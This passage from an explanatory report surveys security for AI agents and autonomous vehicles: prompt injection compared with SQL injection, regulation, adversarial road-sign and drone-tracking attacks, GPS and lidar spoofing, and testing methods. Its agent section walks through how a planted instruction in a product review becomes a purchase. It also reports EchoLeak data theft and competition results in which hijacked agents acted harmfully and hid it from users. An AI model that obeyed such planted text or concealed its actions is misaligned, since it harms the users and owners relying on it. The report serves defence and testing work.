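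Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which he didn't have. This idea applies only partly to agents. In Hardy's case it was always clear which file name had come from the user, but an agent may be unable to tell whose wishes a sentence expresses. The purchasing agent's owner has also deliberately given it permission to pay suppliers, so it would present a valid token even when acting on the stranger's email.

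*Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, traces planted instructions to "reflexive control", a Russian concept from the Cold War. Reflexive control means tricking an opponent into acting against his own interests while he believes he is serving them. The concept describes the attacker's aim well but gives engineers little help in designing defenses.

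Attackers were feeding false data to sensors, caches and trusted programs decades ago, and some of the defences worked, so attacks on perception and memory are not entirely new. But none of those earlier systems had learned its behaviour from examples or read ordinary prose in which any sentence might be taken as an instruction.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to give databases commands. A vulnerable website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so if the visitor types fragments of SQL, the database may run them. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with blanks in it, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text fills the blanks. The database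 treats that text only as values, so it cannot become part of the command.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The developer thinks of the request as the instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as a single text. Like Raghavan and Schneier, he traces the problem to this design. In his view, remedies such as marking which text is data try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

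David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's original confused deputy problem can be fixed, but he thinks designers should assume that a model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and should use ordinary code to limit what happens when it does. He quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. Biba's low-water-mark policy followed much the same logic nearly fifty years earlier. David C says a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too high.

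David C hedges his claim with "may", and his argument is about the model rather than the whole system. The fix for SQL injection changed how programs pass a visitor's text to the database and left the text itself unchanged. Designers can likewise build boundaries into the software around a model, and David C points to research on doing so.

Even with a perfect boundary between instructions and data, an agent could still believe false data, a problem that the SQL comparison tends to hide. If the purchasing agent never treated an email as an instruction, it might still believe a stranger's claim that the supplier had a new bank account. A parameterised query has the same limitation, since it prevents an address from running as code but doesn't check whether the address is correct. The agent can't simply ignore what it reads, because it should change its order if a supplier writes that an item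 is out of stock.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches. He fears the same thing will happen as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### Official positions

NIST's January 2026 request for information divides the risks to agents into two groups. Some are common to all software, such as flaws in authentication or in how a program manages a computer's memory. The others come from the machine learning model inside the agent. They include indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, backdoors, and models that cause harm without any attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. NIST notes that some organisations already use least privilege, an established principle, against these model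 risks, while others use newer methods such as training models to rank instructions by priority. It also asks whether some existing best practices may be unsuitable for agents.

In May, NIST published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel threats and that concerns about these threats are holding back adoption. They agreed just as widely that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

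*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest of more than 80 of the responses, shows how people can hold both views. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, but they also treated agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and rapid action. Several argued that defences inside the model aren't enough and that at least one layer of fixed rules has to sit outside it. Anthropic and Microsoft objected that the US government's definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The same problem arises when an assistant poisons its own memory in a legitimate session.

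This agreement has some value, but it isn't evidence that any control works. The respondents chose to take part, and many sell the products they recommend. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that any design NIST adopts, such as one for giving agents identities, could become a barrier to competitors.

Some of the strongest criticism of existing methods comes from academics. Greenstadt and colleagues, responding for the Computing Research Association, call current security models "inadequate for autonomous agents". Their reasons include that it is unclear how a person should delegate credentials to an agent, and that agents might do such a wide range of things that unusual cases are much harder to test. *Agent Security RFI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It calls secure inputs, monitoring and access control long-standing concerns,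 but says agents add distinct challenges because they interpret instructions, whereas traditional software executes them.

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, told organisations to handle AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and are exposed to many of the same threats as other systems. They also acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that the standards are immature, and that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

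Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing whether today's controls are sufficient with who should be responsible for improving them. None of these bodies claims that the controls are sufficient, and the agencies have the better argument about responsibility. The company's security team is already responsible for the purchasing agent's eight controls. A separate AI team might put a filter in front of the model and never learn that the payment system accepts any account number. But a security team might treat the matter as routine, tick off its existing controls and never ask whether what the agent reads is true.

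### What the law and vehicle standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) names these attacks more explicitly than most laws do. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

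The wording leaves some gaps, however. Article 15 doesn't mention an agent's memory. Indirect prompt injection could come under the Act's description of adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but a court might have to decide. A counterfeit satellite signal deceives a receiver that may contain no AI model, though the general duty to withstand errors and faults in the system's surroundings might cover it. It is also unclear whether someone who posts an ordinary customer review counts as an unauthorised third party. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research.

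None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. An agent that orders supplies for a small manufacturer would most likely fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 15 would not protect the company in the test case even after these dates.

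Road vehicles come under separate rules. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act does not apply Article 15 to them directly, but it requires the European Commission to take that article's requirements into account when writing vehicle legislation. The main cybersecurity rules for the delivery vehicle are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security vendor VicOne, says the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

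Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, put protections in place and test them. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat listed in the annex. Several of those threats concern perception, including false satellite-positioning messages, information from untrusted sources, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the data a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, records a 2024 amendment to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing.

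The protections on the list are more conventional than the threats. For false positioning messages and untrusted sources, the regulation calls for the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. That works for a signed message from a traffic authority, but not for an unsigned satellite signal or an authentic message reporting a road closure that doesn't exist. For falsified driving data, UNECE also suggests comparing several sources of information. This helps check whether the data is true, but an attacker who controls enough of the sources can defeat it, as the power-grid attack shows.

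The list of threats mentions neither adversarial examples nor poisoned training data. Manufacturers still can't ignore these attacks, because the risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", and if a listed protection isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a stop sign attacks no component of the car. The magnet example suggests a broader reading, but how broad would depend on the approval authority.

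Two voluntary standards supply some of the engineering detail. Manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, to meet Regulation 155, according to VicOne. It sets out a process for identifying what needs protection, working out how someone might attack it, and judging how feasible and harmful each attack would be. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so an assessment covers altered road signs only if the engineers think of them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the quality of training and test data. It mainly addresses errors rather than attacks. A team that follows it might find a batch of mislabelled stop signs, but would need a separate assessment to determine whether someone had put them there on purpose.

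## Testing and protecting cameras, positioning and other sensors

Vehicle standards leave engineers to decide whether to include altered road signs in their risk assessment. Engineers need to know how a properly working camera system can misread a sign that people read correctly, both to make that decision and to test for the problem.

### Why small changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The simplest classifier multiplies each number *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

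s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a high score *s* means "stop sign", and an attacker may change each number by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, he subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

|Δs| = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·w̄·n

where w̄ is the average size of a weight. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, let every weight have size 0.01, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The score then shifts by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is ε·w̄·√n, or about 0.015. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula, a shift of 5.9 can take "stop sign" from 95% to 5%, and a person would see no difference in the image.

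Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this reasoning to explain why neural networks are so easy to mislead. Such networks are not simple sums, but developers make them behave almost like sums because that makes them easier to train. The attack in the paper works out how the model's error *J* would change with each input, then moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the error:

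x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here *y* is the correct label and ∇ₓJ lists how steeply the error rises with each input. On images of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. People could still read the digits. Training on random noise hardly helped, since networks trained on two kinds of noise still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered images. An engineer who tests a camera system only with random noise could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

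*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offered a rival to the linear account, but still described that account as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around an image. The original image and its altered version lay in different linear regions, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the account. But the network's output can still rise steadily along a path with many bends, and the attack only needs the slope to point in roughly the right direction, so the arithmetic remains a useful guide to how tiny changes add up.

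### False signals and misread ones

Sensor spoofing and adversarial examples both produce false observations, but they require different defences. When an attacker uses a sticker or a projected image, the camera correctly records real light and the model misinterprets it, so there is no forged signal to detect. Authentication can help only when a signal has a legitimate sender.

| Attack | What reaches the sensor | Can authenticating the signal help? |
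|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit satellite signal | A forged message | Yes, if the satellites sign their messages and the receiver checks them |
| Replayed satellite signal | A genuine message at the wrong time | Partly, because the receiver must also check the timing |
| Laser aimed at a lidar | Pulses that the lidar did not send | In principle, if the lidar marks its own pulses |
| Mirror beside the road | The lidar's own pulses, redirected | No |
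| Sticker, poster or projected image | Real light from a real surface | No |

Europe's Galileo satellites sign their navigation messages. According to *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025), a receiver that checks these signatures will easily detect forgeries designed for unsigned signals. But a receiver calculates its position from how long the signals take to arrive, and the signature doesn't cover arrival time. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so someone who rebroadcasts a genuine message slightly late can change the measured distance and leave the signature intact. The paper describes an earlier replay attack that worked on an authenticating receiver because it kept the delay within the receiver's 30-second tolerance. Another Galileo service is meant to authenticate the ranging signal as well, and *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*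 (2026) provides a simulator for it.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, which made objects appear or disappear in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and caused hazardous driving. The attacker needs no electronics, and checking the source of the pulses would not stop the attack, because every pulse the lidar receives is one it sent.

### Interference with satellite positioning

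Outsiders already interfere with satellite positioning on a large scale. Jamming drowns out the real signals, and it is often combined with spoofing, which transmits counterfeit ones. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that strong jamming first makes a receiver lose the satellites and therefore its position. The receiver then searches for anything that resembles them and locks onto the counterfeit signal, which is even stronger than the jamming. This method is cruder than the gradual takeover of the yacht in 2013, but it can affect every receiver in the area.

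Interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and made some appear to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, takes the count from Windward, a maritime intelligence company, and says armed forces were trying to throw off drones and missiles, not commercial ships. Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports a UN research institute's estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024.

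Some of these incidents end in physical damage. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its displays showed it jumping hundreds of miles south, and the salvage took more than five weeks, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. Faragher counts two groundings and one collision from interference that year, costing close to $100 million in total. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, mentions a highway robbery in which spoofing helped thieves steal a million dollars' worth of tequila. He also points out that ships broadcast their satellite positions to avoid collisions, so one spoofed receiver can mislead every vessel nearby.

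These figures show that false and missing positions are common, but most come from crewed ships, and the largest counts are of jamming. They do not show how often an attacker could steer a driverless vehicle to a place he chose. A jump of hundreds of miles in the Antonia's reported position is easy to detect, but detecting it does not reveal where the ship really is, and the same would apply to the delivery vehicle.

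### Stop signs in the laboratory and on the road

The best-known attack on a camera uses stickers on a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a pattern that would keep working as a car approached. With full knowledge of the classifier, they searched for one that misled it across many photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. They also confined the pattern to patches that could pass for graffiti and penalised colours that a printer would reproduce badly.

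In a laboratory test by Eykholt and colleagues, black and white stickers made one classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image, from 15 combinations of distance and angle. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier misread 84.8% of the sampled frames. No car acted on the classifier's output in these trials. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they made the crop partly random, the rate of misreading as the intended sign fell to an average of 70%. A real car must first find the sign in the scene, using a different kind of model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack did not carry over to detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to one detector.

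More recent experiments have attacked lidar. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers aimed an antenna at a moving car's lidar to make the lidar miss objects. The attack succeeded 167 times out of 200, but only within four metres of a car moving at less than 10 km/h. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to disturb the way a vehicle matches lidar readings to its map. In experiments with ground vehicles, the attack shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, with all three positioning algorithms tested.

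The stop-sign attacks looked much weaker when researchers tried them on cars people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Carmakers keep their detection models secret, so the team designed the stickers using two public models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, driving past the sign three times for each combination, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park.

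Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successes came from the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred to another model only 18.9% of the time in earlier work. A low average success rate across products can therefore hide one product on which an attack works every time.

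Wang and colleagues also found that most of the cars store signs in memory. They showed a car a sign for one second, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

This memory changes the odds for an attacker. Divide the approach to a sign into *k* stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and let *fᵢ* be the attack's success rate in stretch *i*. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. To make a false sign appear, it only has to succeed once:

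hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ)

If the hiding and appearing attacks each have a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, a test that averages over single frames would give both attacks 50%. But the hiding attack must succeed in all five stretches, so it works only 3% of the time, while the appearing attack needs to succeed in just one and works 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rate of the stop-sign stickers this way, it fell from 56.8% to 6.6% against a fully known model.

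The formula treats the stretches as independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of working at 15, so the true hiding rate may be higher. Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. The secrecy of the carmakers' models and differences in how the models were trained may matter as much.

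### Attacks on drones that follow people

Recent studies have tested attacks on commercial drones in flight. Many consumer drones can follow a person by keeping a box around them on the camera image and flying so that the box stays the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking model lock onto a small part of the umbrella. The box shrinks, the drone's software treats this as the person moving away, and the drone flies closer. They chose an umbrella because a projector needs suitable light and a flat surface, and a printed sheet of paper is barely visible to a drone from above.

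Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing how the drones' tracking models worked. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within nine metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights, but never close enough to crash. The two lighter drones, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir, normally follow at about two metres, and they crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter models don't check the tracking result. Only one of their patterns worked on these drones, and its average transfer rate in tests on open-source models was just 18.2%. Laboratory transfer rates overstated the danger to most of the cars and understated it for these drones, so they are a poor substitute for testing the actual product.

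*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) combines a false signal with a misread image. A drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to hold it steady. Sound at the right frequency shakes the gyroscope's vibrating mass, so the sensor reports a rotation that never happened. The gimbal turns the camera to compensate, the view shifts, and the tracking software switches to a different person nearby. Authentication would not help, because the vibration is real and occurs inside the drone's own sensor.

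Li and colleagues attached a sound transducer to the gimbal housing of a commercial drone. In flight, the drone's tracker switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials and lost its target in another 20%. The attack also worked without contact in a bench test, with a speaker about four inches from the gimbal. Longer ranges may be possible with other equipment, but the researchers did not test them. Inspecting the drone after maintenance would be a good and entirely conventional defence against an attached transducer.

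### Making the model harder to mislead

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Instead of choosing parameters that give the lowest average error on ordinary images, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

In this formula, *f* is the model and Δ is the set of changes the defender wants it to withstand. For each training image, an inner search finds the change δ that increases the model's error the most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) gives a similar formula.

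In the digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a low-confidence alarm would have missed many of the remaining mistakes. The model's error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, but on harder image tasks this training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The inner search also makes training take much more computation. The protection may not extend to changes outside Δ, such as a bright sticker in one corner when the model was trained on faint changes across the whole image. If the inner search is weak, an attacker with a stronger one may still succeed.

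Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model returns most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the model gives the leading answer with probability at least *p_A* and any other answer with probability at most *p_B*. No alteration smaller than *R* can then change the system's answer:

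R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. By that measure, a radius of 1.16 is small. The earlier example, which changes every input by 1/255, has a size of about 1.52, so this certificate does not cover it. The certificate also does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which changes three inputs by 1 each and has a size of 1.73. A sticker on a nearby sign can fill hundreds of pixels. Separate certificates exist for patches, but they hold only up to a stated patch size.

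A certificate has other limits. It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may already be wrong. In practice the system estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of failing. The certificate applies to one image at a time and does not cover the vehicle's later decisions, a mirror that redirects lidar beams or a false satellite position.

Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and his colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of images against alterations of up to 0.5. A vehicle could use far fewer copies while driving, but it would get a weaker guarantee or none. Smoothing may still suit a component that handles fixed images and doesn't need quick results, such as a tool that checks map photographs overnight.

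### Comparing sensors and checking plausibility

A vehicle can also compare readings from sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in different ways. For example, it can estimate its movement from its own acceleration and rotation (dead reckoning) and compare the result with its lidar or satellite position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) built a stronger lidar attack that works in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed. They also showed that a comparison with dead reckoning detected the attack and reduced the resulting drift in position. This comparison uses sensors that most vehicles already have.

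However, dead reckoning becomes less reliable the longer it runs. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration adds up to half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The alarm has to tolerate errors of that size, so an attacker who shifts the position slowly enough can avoid setting it off. Wheel sensors, cameras and a map keep the error smaller. A ship on open water has fewer such references, which is one reason Kassas wants receivers to use other radio signals, such as signals from communications satellites, as an independent source of position.

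Attackers can also target several sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates a false camera image with false lidar points so that the two agree. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites other work in which one physical change produced matching errors in camera and lidar data, and concludes that adding sensors does not fully remove the problem. The inventory should show how many sensors one person could deceive at the same time and place, because that number matters here as it did in the power-grid attack.

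The designer also has to decide what the vehicle does when its sensors disagree. If it always acts on the lidar reading, an attacker may need only a laser to deceive it. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, one false reading can stop it in traffic. *Beyond Crash* mentions attacks that exploit this caution to make a vehicle stop and stay stopped. A delivery vehicle could slow down and pull over when its sensors disagree, but each false alarm would then delay it and might endanger the traffic behind it.

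Plausibility checks test whether a reading fits the laws of motion or the usual behaviour of an object. Simple ones, such as a limit on how far a position may jump in a second, need very little computation. More elaborate ones use learned models. PercepGuard, for example, examines how the box around an object has moved over the last ten frames and raises an alarm if the movement does not fit a pedestrian. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases under the basic umbrella attack and in 0.7% of cases without an attack.

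They then redesigned the pattern so that the box would shrink more naturally, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8%. Against one tracking model, the attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 78.7% to 76.8%. A second checker, VOGUES, still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases, but it also did so in 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella. An operator would probably soon switch it off because of the false alarms. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes spoofed signals as false "yet physically plausible", and an attacker who knows the check can deliberately make them plausible.

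Hardware changes can block or weaken some of these attacks. Shielding a gyroscope from sound would block the attack on the gimbal, but Li and colleagues say it is costly and often requires a substantial redesign. In their simulations, raising the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second also reduced the attack's success, because the view shifts less between frames. Using trackers that take an object's appearance into account did not help. They switched to the wrong target more often than simpler trackers did, partly because the simpler ones tended to lose the target altogether.

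### How to test

A useful test starts with the outcomes the operator cares about. For the delivery vehicle, these could be running a stop sign, leaving the lane, braking without cause or stopping and failing to move again. The share of misread images is a poor measure of these outcomes, as the effect of sign memory showed. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, traces how each attack would have to spread through the system to cause harm. For instance, a laser attack that erases an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only if the software relies mainly on the lidar and the attack continues mostly uninterrupted while the object is close. Testing the lidar alone would therefore not show whether the attack would cause a collision.

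Tests therefore have to run the whole system in a loop, with each action changing what the sensors observe next. Simulation lets testers repeat crashes safely and vary the weather, speed and position of the attacker. Field trials are still necessary because simulated sensors don't reproduce everything that affects real ones. In the gimbal study, the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of simulated trials and in 80% of real flights. Slow trials on an empty site can instead understate an attack's effect, because a car at 5 mph has far longer to spot a sign than it would at 30 mph.

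Each trial needs two comparisons, one with no change and one with a harmless change of the same kind, such as a plain umbrella or ordinary graffiti. Without the harmless version, a team may credit an attack for tracking errors that any umbrella would cause, or credit a defence for alarms that any graffiti would trigger.

Testers should then attack the defence itself. Those trying to get past a plausibility check should know how it works and have time to redesign the attack, since the difference between 60.7% and 2.8% came entirely from redesigning the attack with that knowledge. They should also try the cheapest methods available to each person in the inventory. A stranger on the pavement can hold up a mirror or put a sticker on a sign, but only someone with access to the depot could attach a transducer.

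The number of trials limits what a test can show. If an attack fails in all of three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Six crashes in ten flights are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. To show that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a team needs roughly 300 trials with no successes, and the result holds only for that attack in those conditions. Few teams can run 300 trials with a real car for every sticker they test on a sign. They can run most of the trials in simulation, use field trials to check whether the simulation predicts the outcomes, and repeat the worst cases whenever the supplier updates the model.

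The report to the operator should give separate results for each vehicle, sign and software version. An average miss rate of 6.67% would not show that one car missed the stop sign every time. If the vehicle passes its camera images to a language-capable model, the trials also need to include written signs that the model might follow as commands.

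## Testing and protecting an agent against instructions hidden in what it reads

Software agents are more exposed to planted commands than a vehicle that reads road signs, because they usually read much more text. The purchasing agent reads emails, product pages and customer reviews all day, and strangers write many of them.

### How a planted sentence becomes an action

Suppose a clerk asks the purchasing agent to reorder steel brackets, and someone has hidden an instruction in a customer review.

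1. The software around the model assembles its input. It joins the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the clerk's request into one sequence of tokens.
2. The model responds by asking for a product page. The software fetches the page and adds its text, reviews included, to the same sequence.
3. The model processes the whole sequence to produce its next step. Labels and training may lead it to give the clerk more weight than the page, but, as Raghavan and Schneier pointed out, nothing enforces this.
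4. If the hidden instruction prevails, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. This one orders a thousand of the wrong brackets.
5. The software confirms that the call has the right format and that the agent may place orders, and then places the order.

An adversarial example works earlier, by making the model misread its input. In a prompt injection, the model reads the words correctly but wrongly obeys them, so improving its reading accuracy does not make it safer. Developers also can't solve this by training a model to ignore every instruction in outside text. If the clerk asks the agent to return faulty brackets using the steps on the supplier's website, the agent has to follow those steps.

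### EchoLeak

Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form of prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a year after Simon Willison's account of the basic attack.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could make Copilot send out sensitive information without the user doing anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

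Microsoft handled EchoLeak much like any other software flaw. It published an advisory, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. The entry in GCVE, an online vulnerability database, classes it as injection, the category that includes SQL injection. That category covers failures to neutralise "special elements" in text, but ordinary English sentences don't contain such elements.

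Each catalogue entry also covers one flaw in one product. A buyer who finds no entry for an agent learns only that nobody has reported a flaw in it.

### What the tests have measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published one of the first government tests of these attacks in January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The test used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated offices, bank accounts, travel bookings and chat channels. In each scenario, an agent works on a legitimate task and comes across a planted instruction to do something else. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

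The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The agent was the same in both tests, so the first success rate was low mostly because the attacks were old.

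*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much bigger test, a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

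Participants controlled one passage of the material the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and text hidden in a marketing message gets it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In almost every scenario, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of the attack. The agents therefore took harmful actions more often than the headline rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment requirement in roughly half of those.

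The success rates Dziemian and colleagues report are a weak upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because an expert with the same information as the participants could do better than the average. The rates cover everyone's attempts, including beginners' first guesses, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess at both.

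Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady pace, which suggests that they were not running out of ideas. When the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on the most resistant model and expect them to carry over to weaker ones. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

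### Newer models

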